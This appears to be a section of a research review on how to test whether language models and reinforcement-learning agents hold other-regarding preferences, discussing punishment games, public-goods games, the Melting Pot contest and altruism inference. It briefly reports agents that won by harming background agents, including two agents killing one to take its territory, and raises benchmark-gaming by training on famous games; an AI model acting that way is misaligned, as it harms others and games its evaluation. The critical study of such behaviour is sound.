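Actors can also spend their own payoff to reduce that of someone who has behaved unfairly, which is called costly punishment. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults. Each actor watched one player divide 30 points with another, in a split ranging from 15:15 to 20:10. The actor had 10 points of its own and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's points to zero. The recipient got no compensation. Every actor faced all 60 combinations of division and cost, with new players each time.

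The researchers built agents from four models and gave each agent the age, gender and personality scores of a real participant. All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished far more at 16:14 than at 15:15, but greater inequality had little further effect.

Cost also restrained the language models less than it restrained people. Liu and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each decision from four factors. Cost accounted for about 31% of the factors' combined influence in people and between 11% and 28% in the language models. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, punished more as the cost rose. The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people than the other two.

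At the higher costs, Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain the punishment. Suppose the division is 16:14 and punishing costs 9 points. An actor that does nothing has 10 points and is behind the other players by 6 and 4, so its utility is 10 − 5α. If it punishes, it has 1 point, the divider has none and the victim has 14, so its utility is 1 − 6.5α − 0.5β, which is lower for any α and β of zero or more. A positive w cannot explain the punishment either, because punishing raises nobody's payoff. An actor that pays 9 points is probably following a rule that unfair people deserve punishment. Its choice depends on how the divider treated the victim, but doesn't improve the victim's outcome.

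By the first of Mao and colleagues' criteria, the models' lower sensitivity to cost would make them look more morally committed than people. Applying the second criterion would require knowing whether the models would also give up 9 of their 10 points for something morally neutral, which Liu and colleagues did not test. People also earned 0.01 yuan per point while the models earned nothing, so it is not surprising that a cost existing only in the prompt restrained the models less.

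The lack of real stakes cannot be the whole explanation, though. None of the four models had anything to lose, yet the reasoning models responded to cost in the same direction as people, while GPT-3.5 responded in the opposite direction. Models evidently differ in how they treat a stipulated cost. Wording also mattered here. When Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings during the task, without changing any payoffs, both people and models punished more, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people.

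### Predicting behaviour without settling the motive

Chen and colleagues reply to many of these objections by narrowing the question to which action a system chooses under given incentives, and whether that choice is stable across descriptions with the same payoffs. If it is, an evaluator can predict what the system will do without knowing whether the tokens are a reward to it, where its fairness came from, or what preferences it has. A company that lets a model negotiate contracts has good reason to want such predictions.

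This is a good reply to the objection that the payoffs are only stipulated, as long as the model will also face stipulated payoffs in use. A model that negotiates for a firm, for example, reads about the money in a prompt and never receives it. But the firm's money belongs to somebody, and Araujo and Uhlig's Llama and the Mistral model in Cook and colleagues' experiment both behaved very differently when advising someone. The test therefore has to give the model the same role it will have in use.

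The reply also answers the objection about recall if the evaluator can vary the games enough. Chen and colleagues propose drawing new payoffs, stories and institutional settings for each test, so that a developer cannot train a model to recognise a few famous games and play them fairly. They add that playing fairly regardless of the payoffs would reveal that a model had been trained this way.

Stability across wordings is therefore not sufficient evidence of concern for others. A model that always gives half is perfectly stable, but it would give half even to a recipient who was already rich or could not use the money. To attribute an other-regarding preference to a model, an evaluator needs to see that its choices stay the same when only the description changes and shift when the recipient's outcome changes. DeepSeek and Claude met the first condition fairly well in *Benevolent Dictators?*,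 but the paper did not test the second. GPT-4o's insensitivity to payoffs suggests that it would do badly on the second condition.

Even a stable result applies only to the model that produced it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that because earlier work usually tested three to seven models from one or two companies, it is hard to separate a model's behaviour from its developer's training choices. It tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Chen and colleagues would certify a model only for a particular version, system prompt, set of tools and area of use, and would retest it whenever one of these changed. This seems a sensible precaution, given how much the gifts in *Benevolent Dictators?* changed with a single system prompt.

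## Cooperation scores and altruism estimates in groups of agents

Evaluators often score cooperation by the reward a group earns or by how much its members contribute to a common pool. A high score does not by itself show that the members care about one another. When a group plays together for many rounds, each member's choices affect what the others do next, so a member that cares only about itself may still have good reasons to cooperate.

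### A selfish agent that contributes

In a public-goods game, each player chooses how much of its money to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players, whatever each put in. Suppose two players each receive 10 points per round for 20 rounds, and the experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6. A player that contributes c while its partner contributes p earns

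$$10 - c + \frac{1.6\,(c + p)}{2} = 10 - 0.2c + 0.8p$$

Each point a player contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.2 points and raises its partner's by 0.8. In a single round, a selfish player should contribute nothing, and a player whose weight w on its partner's payoff is above 0.25 should contribute everything.

Now suppose the partner contributes 10 points in the first round and then copies the player's contribution from the previous round. Contributing a point still lowers the player's payoff by 0.2 in the current round, but the partner's matching point raises it by 0.8 in the next.

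| The player's plan | Its own total over 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Contribute nothing | 208 |
| Contribute 10 in every round | 320 |
| Contribute 10 in rounds 1 to 19 and nothing in round 20 | 322 |

A purely selfish player does best by contributing an average of 9.5 points out of 10. Its selfishness shows only in the last round, when contributing can no longer bring repayment. An experimenter could detect the selfishness sooner by fixing the partner's contributions in advance, so that the player gets nothing back for being generous.

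Repayment is only one such reason. If bystanders can see who contributes, a good reputation may attract better partners later. If the environment pays every member the same amount, as in the foraging game of Okada and colleagues, an agent that raises the group's reward also raises its own. Some cooperation is just convention. Drivers don't need to care about one another to keep to the same side of the road, since anyone who switched sides would probably crash.

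A low group score is also weak evidence that agents lack concern for others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) built agents with known preferences, which makes them useful positive controls. They gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others, expressed as an angle. A target of 0° gives all the reward to the agent, 45° divides it equally, and 90° gives it all to the others. The agent receives a penalty when the actual division differs from its target.

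The agents played two games in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples regrows only if the players leave some unpicked. In Cleanup, the game from Hughes and colleagues, somebody has to clean the water.

| Population | Average group reward, HarvestPatch | Average group reward, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All agents at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All agents at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All agents at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
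| Varied targets averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Cleanup, the 45° agents and the selfish agents earned similar group rewards, although their preferences are quite different. This may be partly because the penalty depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a 45° agent avoids it when everyone earns equally little. The mixed populations earned more than three times as much as the purely altruistic ones, even though their targets were less altruistic on average, so ranking these populations by group reward would put them in the wrong order of altruism.

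### Melting Pot and its contest

Melting Pot, the suite that includes the fruit-picking environment Daycare, tests how well trained agents deal with partners they have never met. In each of its more than 250 test scenarios, the agents under test, called the focal population, share an environment with background agents that the organisers trained separately. Developers can train their agents in the environment beforehand, but not with those background agents. The focal agents are the majority in resident scenarios and the minority in visitor scenarios.

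*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the organisers' account of a contest held in 2023. The contest used four environments with 7 to 16 players, including a version of Cleanup and one based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the final phase, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The score was the average reward per focal agent, rescaled so that anything above 1 beat the best existing method. Eight teams scored above 1.

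Some background agents respond to what others do, such as one the organisers built for Cleanup that cleans only when other players are cleaning. A focal agent that cleans alongside it may be acting out of concern for others, or may have learned that its own cleaning gets the background agent to clean, much like the selfish player facing a partner that copies it.

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But their score counted only the focal agents' rewards, so a team could score well by harming the background agents. The winning team wrote separate rules by hand for each environment, with code to distinguish its own agents from the others. High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, and the problem was worst among the hand-written entries. In one video, two focal agents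 work together to kill the only background agent and then share its territory.

Trivedi and colleagues suggest that future contests add a second score for the background agents' reward. Such a score would have penalised this behaviour, but an agent's motive would still be unclear, because it can benefit its neighbours as a by-product of something it does for itself.

### Ability profiles behind the scores

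In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest to find out what the successful agents were good at. The organisers had labelled each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 social demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Some labels always appeared together, so Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicates. They also dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven: prosocial newcomers, visiting, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

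Their statistical model gives each entry an ability θ for each demand, and a single "base chance" ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors:

$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if demand } j \text{ is present}\\ \rho & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

Because the factors multiply, being strong in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. Tešić and colleagues estimated each entry's abilities from its own scores across the scenarios.

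They found that high scorers did not consistently have higher prosocial abilities. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, convention following and prosocial newcomers. Teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly distinguished the entries. High scorers had a higher base chance, however. The table compares the contest's top-scoring entry with one from Team 10, using the full set of estimates.

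| Estimate | Top entry (Team 1) | Team 10 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Visiting | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The gap in reciprocity is well outside the margins of error, but the ranges for convention following and prosocial newcomers overlap slightly. The model also predicted scores poorly for some entries, and Tešić and colleagues limited their own comparison to entries for which it explained more than a quarter of the variation.

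A low reciprocity ability mainly shows that an entry's score falls a lot when a scenario calls for reciprocity. The entry can still outscore one with a higher ability. When no demand is present, the model predicts a score of 0.84⁷, or about 0.29, for the top entry and 0.15 for Team 10's. When reciprocity is the only demand, it predicts about 0.14 and 0.13. The top entry stays marginally ahead, even though its estimated reciprocity ability is lower, because its higher base chance enters the product six times. Team 10's entry overtakes it when the scenario also demands something else Team 10's entry is better at, such as convention following or prosocial newcomers.

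Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit. This is plausible, but the base-chance result supports it less than it seems to. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so most of the factors in a typical prediction are the base chance, and an entry with a high average score will tend to get a high base chance for that reason alone. The low rewards of the background agents are more direct evidence.

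The analysis also does not account for the environment. The top entry did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where reciprocity matters, so its low reciprocity estimate could reflect trouble with that one game.

Even perfect estimates of these abilities would not measure concern for others, because they are still based on the focal agents' own reward. The selfish player that contributes in 19 of 20 rounds, for example, is very good at reciprocity. To test whether an agent has an other-regarding preference, an evaluator would have to change what the background agents get from its behaviour while keeping their responses to it the same.

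### Language models told that they are playing themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica had language models play the 20-round game described above. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In one condition they told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent", and in the other they used the model's own name to tell it, falsely, that it was playing against itself. They also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction, and ran 100 games for each combination of instructions in each condition.

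The table shows how many more points per round the models contributed, on average, when they believed they were playing themselves.

| Model | Both told to prioritise collective welfare | Both given only the rules | Both told to prioritise their own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

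The last column could reflect self-interest, which is a simpler explanation than favouritism towards one's own kind. If a selfish player expects a copy of itself to choose the same contribution, c, the formula becomes 10 + 0.6c, and the player earns most by contributing all 10 points. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the opponent had similar reasoning abilities. This explanation doesn't cover the first column, since expecting matching choices should also encourage a model that cares about collective welfare to contribute. Long and Teplica wonder whether those models were wary of being exploited, but they don't claim to know why the name mattered.

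The design also lacks a condition in which the opponent has another model's name. Without it, we can't tell whether the models responded to playing themselves or to having a named opponent. The experimenters also restated the rules and the opponent's name every round, which may have affected the results. In one game, Sonnet 4 remarked that this was the seventh reminder.

A second study used reworded instructions and left out the reminders and the request for reasoning. The average differences shrank to 1.3 points or less for every model and combination of instructions, and many changed direction. For instance, with both models told to prioritise their own payoff, Llama 4 and Qwen3 now gave slightly less when they thought they were playing themselves. Differences persisted in the first round, where they cannot be reactions to the opponent's play but could still reflect expectations about it.

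A third study had four real copies of each model play together, with 50 games per condition. When Sonnet 4 was prompted to prioritise collective welfare, it gave up to 2.5 points more if told it was playing itself, whereas in the earlier studies it gave less. The incentives also changed. If four players share the pool equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each point contributed and so loses 0.6, compared with 0.2 in the two-player game. A difference in contributions between the two-player and four-player games is therefore not evidence that the models placed more or less weight on their partners' payoffs.

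Contributions in the final rounds are better evidence of motive than average contributions. Llama 4's contributions often fell sharply towards the end of the first study, and in the second it always cut its contribution in the last round. A selfish player would do the same once others could no longer reciprocate. The model might also be imitating people, whose contributions tend to decline in these games. In either case, its earlier contributions are poor evidence that it cares about the other players.

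### Two hundred and twenty-five residents

Larger groups introduce a further difficulty, which is to decide whose interests are in conflict. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 language-model agents in a simulated city with nine blocks, each with room for 50. They adapted a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed how individual choices about where to live can produce patterns that nobody intended. In their version, a resident's utility depends only on ρ, the fraction of its block that is full:

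$$u(\rho) = \begin{cases}2\rho & \text{if } \rho \le 0.5\\ 1.5 - \rho & \text{if } \rho > 0.5\end{cases}$$

Utility peaks at 1 when a block is exactly half full. It falls more slowly above that point than below it, so residents of a sparse block have an incentive to move to one that is slightly more than half full, which leaves their old neighbours worse off.

An agent running on DeepSeek-R1 faced the opposite choice. It could stay in its block for a utility of 0.98 or move to a sparser one for 0.96. The reported figures fit a move from a block of 26 residents to one of 23. The 25 residents left behind would each gain 0.02 and the 23 new neighbours would each gain 0.04. After subtracting the agent's loss of 0.02, the city's total utility would rise by 1.40. The agent moved and explained that the collective gain outweighed its small loss.

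Li and colleagues ran six models until at least 90% of the agents had stopped moving. They classified each move by its effect on the agent and the city, counting it as altruistic if it helped the city without benefiting the agent, and as egoistic if it harmed the city without harming the agent.

| Model | City's final utility as a share of the maximum | "Altruistic" moves | "Egoistic" moves | Moves that harmed both |
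|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.3% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.000 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.000 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They conclude that the first three models are "adaptive egoists" and the last three "altruistic optimizers", and that the difference is intrinsic to the models. The gap is large and persisted across three versions of the prompt, but there are several other ways to explain it.

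The prompt drew the agents' attention to the city's interests. Every version defined a "collective reward", and the main one asked each agent to explain its choice in terms of both its personal reward and the collective one. A model that follows instructions closely may take that as a request to balance the two. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini behaved much the same when the prompt didn't ask them to consider both, so that instruction cannot be the whole cause, but the prompt still defined the collective reward. A prompt that gave only the personal utility function and the number of people in each block would show whether agents work out the effect on others and act on it without being told to.

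The percentages may also partly reflect competence, because the agents had to calculate their own utilities. A third of Qwen2.5-7B's moves left both the agent and the city worse off, which looks more like error than egoism. The percentages may also be based on very few moves. Gemini's 53.8% for altruistic moves and 38.5% for moves that helped both sides are what 7 and 5 moves out of 13 would give.

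A more fundamental problem is that individual and collective interests conflict only in the short run. In the city's best state, every block is half full and every resident has a utility of 1, the maximum. The DeepSeek agent that accepted 0.96 had a utility of 1 at the next step. A far-sighted selfish agent might make the same move, although it would rather wait for someone else to do it. To test for real sacrifice, the experimenters could change the setup so that reaching the city's best state leaves whoever moves permanently worse off.

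The city's score is only loosely tied to altruism. With o1-mini, the score rose from 0.856 to 0.936 of the maximum when the agents were instead prompted to consider how their actions affected other people's decisions and to plan for the long term, even though none of the model's moves were altruistic.

Li and colleagues also added a message board where residents could post anonymously and like one another's posts. This raised o1-mini's city to 0.934 and its altruistic moves from 0.3% to 2.7%. They see the board as a way for egoistic agents to learn altruism. But o1-mini's most popular post, with 1,981 likes, urged residents to keep densities balanced by staying where they were, and self-interested residents could follow that convention to avoid being crowded out. With the board, DeepSeek-V3.1's altruistic moves fell from 31.2% to 6.2%. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Prosocial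 Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*, found that unequal policies in a simulated society also suppressed agents' prosocial behaviour.

### Inferring an altruism weight from play

Researchers can try to infer the preferences that produced cooperation instead of scoring the cooperation itself. One way is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

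Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this to groups. They assume that each agent i has a private reward, rᵢ, and an altruism weight, λᵢ, and that in a group of n agents it acts to maximise

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

The weight λ multiplies the average of the other agents' private rewards, so in a two-player game this is the weighted model with λ in place of w. Altruism is hard to estimate because the researcher doesn't know the private rewards, and an agent's unusual tastes can look just like altruism.

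Suppose an actor can either cook or rest, and cooking gives its partner b units of reward. Let x be how much more the actor privately likes cooking than resting. Cooking is then worth x + λb more to the actor. If its choices are somewhat random, a standard assumption is that it cooks with probability

$$P(\text{cook}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x + \lambda b)}}$$

When the partner's b is 1, the actor cooks 73% of the time. This implies that x + λ = 1, but any pair of values with that sum fits the observation.

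| Possible actor | x | λ | Cooks when b = 1 | Cooks when b = 0 | Cooks when b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, likes cooking | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Altruistic, indifferent to cooking | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% | 95% |
| Spiteful, loves cooking | 2 | −1 | 73% | 88% | 27% |

Pairing the actor with someone who gains nothing from its cooking, or three times as much as the current partner, separates the explanations because λb changes while x stays the same. Two values of b give two equations for the two unknowns, x and λ. Watching the same pair for longer would only measure the 73% more precisely.

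In practice b is unknown too, because it depends on the partner's private rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that researchers can still recover every agent's altruism weight exactly, and its private rewards up to a constant, if they observe each agent in two different groups and the groups behave differently enough. This requires only one more agent than the group size. For example, three agents can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them. The proof assumes that the observed play is an equilibrium, in which each agent responds to the others about as well as its randomness allows.

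Their most successful method relaxes that assumption. It first estimates, for each group, how likely each agent is to take each action in each situation. It then searches for private rewards and weights that would make each agent's estimated behavior close to its best response to the others, in all the groups at once.

They tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they knew, so every experiment had a positive control. In randomly generated three-player games, the error in the estimated weights was 0.024 on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of play from only one group, the error was 0.352. Two existing methods, which also used one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. One of the new methods had an error of only 0.059 with a single group, but became unreliable in four-player games.

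A kitchen simulation showed why separating private rewards from altruism matters. Three chefs worked in pairs, all with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, which made them selfish or slightly spiteful. One liked delivering food, one liked cooking it and one liked both. The method estimated the weights with an error of 0.008 from records of all three pairs, compared with 0.076 from a single pair. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred private rewards to build an AI partner with whatever altruism weight they chose. With their method, a higher weight made the human-like chef better off. With an older method, a higher weight didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the AI was promoting something the chef did not want.

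These agents had exactly the kind of preferences the method assumes, but a real group may not. The formula has no term for inequity aversion, so an agent that helps only those who have less than itself would get a single weight that describes neither how it treats them nor how it treats everyone else. The method also assumes that agents know one another's private rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. The Swiss children who shared more sweets with their own school than with another would violate the second assumption. If an actor likes one partner more than another, changing partners changes both λ and b, so the two equations contain three unknowns. A better test for such an actor would keep the same partner and change how much that partner gains.

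Repayment can mislead the method as well. The method assumes that an agent's choice depends only on the current state of the game. If that state does not record what each player contributed in the previous round, the method cannot represent a partner that returns favours. The selfish player from the public-goods example would then appear to give up 0.2 points to give its partner 0.8 in 19 consecutive rounds, and the method would have to attribute this to a private taste for contributing or an altruism weight above 0.25.

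## Where differences in motivation break the comparison

An altruism weight works like an exchange rate. It measures how much of its own payoff an actor will give up for a unit of someone else's, so it depends on how much the actor wants its own payoff as well as on how much it cares about the other. Let m be the strength of the first motive and a the strength of the second:

u = m × own payoff + a × other's payoff

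An actor gives up c so that the recipient gains b whenever a × b is greater than m × c. Its choices therefore reveal only the ratio a/m, which is the weight w from the earlier formulas. A hungry chimpanzee with strong concern for its neighbour and a well-fed one with only slight concern could both have a w of 0.5.

This rarely causes trouble within one experiment, as long as all the actors want the payoff about equally, but it causes a lot when researchers compare an ape with a child, or a child with a language model, because the actors may differ in m even if they have the same a. Before making such a comparison, researchers need to know what each actor wants and how to tell.

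### What each actor wants

| Payoff to the actor | How the experimenter knows the actor wants it | How to raise the motive | How to lower or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, for an ape | It works for food when alone | Use a favourite food, or test before a meal | Feed it first, or offer it no food |
| Play and approval, for a child | It returns to the toy, or helps more after praise | Use a more exciting toy, or praise the child | Let it get bored with the toy, and keep the adult silent and facing away |
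| Programmed reward, for a reinforcement learning agent | The reward function is in the code | Increase the reward for fruit relative to other rewards, then retrain | Set that reward to zero, then retrain |
| Simulated energy, for a homeostatic agent | The energy level and the drive formula are in the code | Start it with low energy | Hold its energy at the set point |
| Stipulated payoff, for a language model | Its choices follow the stated amount when nobody else can gain | Write a larger number in the prompt | Write zero, or say that nobody can use the payoff |

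The homeostatic agent is the most like an animal here. An experimenter can make a trained agent hungry by lowering its energy, and it will respond at once, without retraining, if it observes its energy level. With a child, the experimenter can take away the toy but not the memories of praise, so approval may still motivate the child when no adult is watching.

The last row of the table is the most doubtful, because changing a stipulated payoff changes only the words that the model reads. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, tested whether such words can motivate a model at all. They adapted a method from animal research, in which an animal might have to endure an uncomfortable temperature to get better food. They told nine language models to get the most points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number earning that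 many points. They added that choosing 3 would cause "a momentary feeling of pain", and varied its stated intensity. A model could avoid the pain by giving up one point.

When the prompt mentioned no pain, all nine models chose 3 in each of 50 runs. When it rated the pain from 1 to 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 at low ratings and switched away from 3 once the rating passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. In a second experiment, choosing 2 brought pleasure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept choosing the points however intense the pleasure was.

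A stipulated payoff can therefore have a graded effect on a model's choices, much as food does on an animal's. But the prompt in this game made points the goal, and a dictator game often sets no such goal, so a model's m could be quite different there. The models may also have been responding to particular words. When the prompt described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ increasingly avoided it as the words got stronger, then went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent in detail how pain and pleasure motivate people, but they do not treat their game as a test of whether models feel anything.

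*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what a model says it prefers with what it chooses, then adds hypothetical costs and rewards. The paper counts choices that fit a single preference ordering as evidence that the model's preferences are stable. A check like this would be useful before any test of generosity, because a gift is hard to interpret when we don't know whether the model wanted what it gave away.

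### When giving is not a sacrifice

Giving something up is a sacrifice only if the giver wants it, and whether the giver wants it can change within minutes. Suppose a homeostatic agent's drive is the square of its distance from a set point of 0, and a meal adds 0.1 to its energy. If its energy is −0.5, eating lowers its drive from 0.25 to 0.16. If its energy is 0, eating raises its drive to 0.01, so the agent is better off without the meal. An observer who counted only meals given away would score giving up the meal the same in both cases.

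An ape that has just eaten, or a child who is tired of a toy, can look generous just because they don't want what they are giving away. The experimenter can at least check whether the ape still takes the food or the child still plays with the toy. Johnson and Obradovich's token baseline was a similar check for language models.

When an agent's reward includes its partner's outcome, helping serves the agent's own goal, so we have to measure its sacrifice only by the fruit it gives up. We measure a child's sacrifice the same way, by the sweets given up rather than by overall satisfaction.

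Even with the accounting settled, the amount of helping is a poor basis for comparison, because programmers choose the size of the social term. If a tall agent with β = 0.75 helped more than toddlers and one with β = 0.25 helped less, we would learn little about how machines differ from children. Nobody chose how much chimpanzees care about one another, so we can learn something about chimpanzees and children from a difference in how much they help.

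One could reply that children's motives have causes too. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* argues that researchers can use principles from reinforcement learning to study human moral cognition, then apply their findings to the design of artificial agents. In its example, an agent in a simulated environment learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. If the same principles describe both kinds of learner, a programmed concern for a partner may serve the same function as one that a child gets from evolution and upbringing. This is a good argument for treating the programmed concern as a real preference, but it doesn't make the amounts of concern in agents and children comparable.

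### Expected answers and imaginary recipients

Developers train language models to be helpful, so a model may give because giving is the expected answer. Keeling and colleagues describe the more general problem that a model trained on human writing, and then trained to behave like a helpful assistant, can show the outward signs of an experience without having it. Such a model could presumably also appear generous without caring about the recipient.

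Children respond to expectations as well, and a two-year-old who hands over food after an adult asks for it may only be complying. But an experimenter can have the adult stay silent and see whether the child still helps. A language model in a dictator game can't be tested this way, because it acts only when prompted, and prompting it to say how much it will give is already a kind of request.

Helping the person who asks can also conflict with concern for other people. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts but often helped with them when asked. It always refused in a control scenario where the user's intent was explicitly malicious. The mismatch mainly involved acts that harm nobody, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would treat a possible victim. A more direct test would keep the request the same and vary how much a third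 party loses if the model complies. If the model complied less often as the loss grew, its choice would depend on the third party's outcome and not just on the request.

There may also be no recipient to benefit. An ape's choice determines whether its neighbour eats, but the stranger who receives $5 from a language model is usually just a phrase in the prompt. *How could we know when a robot was a moral patient* (2021) proposes that an artificial system's interests count morally to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with beings, such as animals, whose interests we already take into account. A stranger who exists only in a prompt has no cognitive mechanisms. The criterion is harder to apply when the recipient is a second language model.

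Someone who gives money to an imaginary stranger can still be showing an other-regarding preference if they believe the stranger is real and act out of concern. But the test then depends partly on what the giver believes about the recipient, and those beliefs may differ between the groups that researchers want to compare.

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* compared judgements about a human boy and a humanoid robot in three developmental studies with 415 participants and a further study of 156 adults. Children generally thought that the robot had a mental life and moral standing. As they got older, they tended to deny that it could have experiences and gave it less moral standing. Two children of different ages who shared sweets with the same robot would therefore tend to see it as a different kind of recipient.

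Researchers cannot reliably tell whether a language model takes the recipient in a prompt to be real. The fairest human comparison may be people who answer the same hypothetical question with no money at stake, since participants who play for real money know that their choices have consequences. Experimenters could also make the recipient real by paying a charity whatever the model gives, but the model could not check that they had paid, and its own share would still be only a number in a prompt.

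### The case for like-for-like tests

Mao and colleagues think researchers can compare people and machines directly despite such differences. Their best argument is that human motives are hidden too. The charity volunteer might lie about their motives or not know them, so observers of people also have to change what people stand to gain or lose and watch what happens. An experimenter can do this with any actor, human or machine, whose gains and losses can be changed.

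The method also avoids some long-running disputes about people, because it doesn't depend on whether an actor learned to help or was born with the tendency, or on whether moral decisions rely on a special faculty or on general intelligence. But the actor must be able to adapt during the test, as the tall agents could. In a workshop abstract, Mao and colleagues say that morally motivated behaviour should persist as the sacrifice it requires grows, "regardless of the nature of agent".

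Mao and colleagues build on a 2022 framework by Weidinger, Reinecke and Haas that draws on developmental psychology. They describe it as breaking moral cognition into specific targets, such as whether an agent helps without being rewarded. This seems sensible, because a psychologist can test whether a toddler picks up a dropped marker without first deciding whether toddlers are moral beings.

Even this narrow target means different things for different actors. "Without being rewarded" is clear enough for a toddler who gets no toy cube for helping. A tall agent that avoids a penalty by helping gets no extra fruit but does get a higher total reward, so whether its helping counts as unrewarded depends on whether "reward" means fruit or total reward.

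The opposing view is that human moral judgement often depends on intention, which may have no counterpart in machines, as Mao and colleagues accept. If it has none, a matched test may have no common property to measure, and it remains unclear how to compare the moral behaviour of people and machines.

When we infer motives from the behaviour of apes and children, we also rely on knowing that their brains and evolutionary histories are like ours. Keeling and colleagues argue similarly that animals' trade-offs are evidence of pain partly because their nervous systems resemble ours, so the same trade-offs are weaker evidence of pain in a language model.

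*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains the gap using three levels of description proposed by the vision scientist David Marr: what problem a system solves and why, what representations and processes it uses, and how it physically carries them out. A machine can resemble people at any one level without resembling them at the others. A child and an artificial agent might both help less when they have to give up more to help, but the processes behind that behaviour may have little in common.

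The right position depends on what researchers want to compare. An other-regarding preference requires neither intention nor feeling, so a behavioural test can detect one in a machine. But matched behaviour does not by itself show that a machine and a child deliberate in the same way or feel the same concern. Mao and colleagues point out that people tend to judge volunteering for selfish reasons more harshly than not volunteering at all. Making that kind of judgement about a machine requires evidence about its motives as well as how far it crosses a desert.

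### The right answer for the right reason

Some researchers want evaluators to test which considerations produce a language model's answer. The philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors, including researchers from Google DeepMind, published a roadmap in *Nature* for this kind of testing. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

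They propose questions that a model cannot have seen before, asked in several wordings and formats. Evaluators would then vary some details that matter morally and some that do not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Current models can fail at the simpler task of being consistent. UAB Reporter describes a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a brief reply. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also describes models as brittle and inconsistent when values conflict. In a dictator game, a competent model's gift would depend on whether the recipient can use the money, but not on whether the prompt says "BTC" or "Bitcoin".

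One objection is that people disagree about which considerations are right. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers evaluating the moral competence of language models and found that three-quarters compared the models' judgements with a reference answer. They argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer. May and his co-authors also accept that norms vary between cultures, which no test can resolve. A test for other-regarding preferences mostly avoids this difficulty because the definition already specifies the relevant consideration, which is what the recipient gets, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether giving away half is right.

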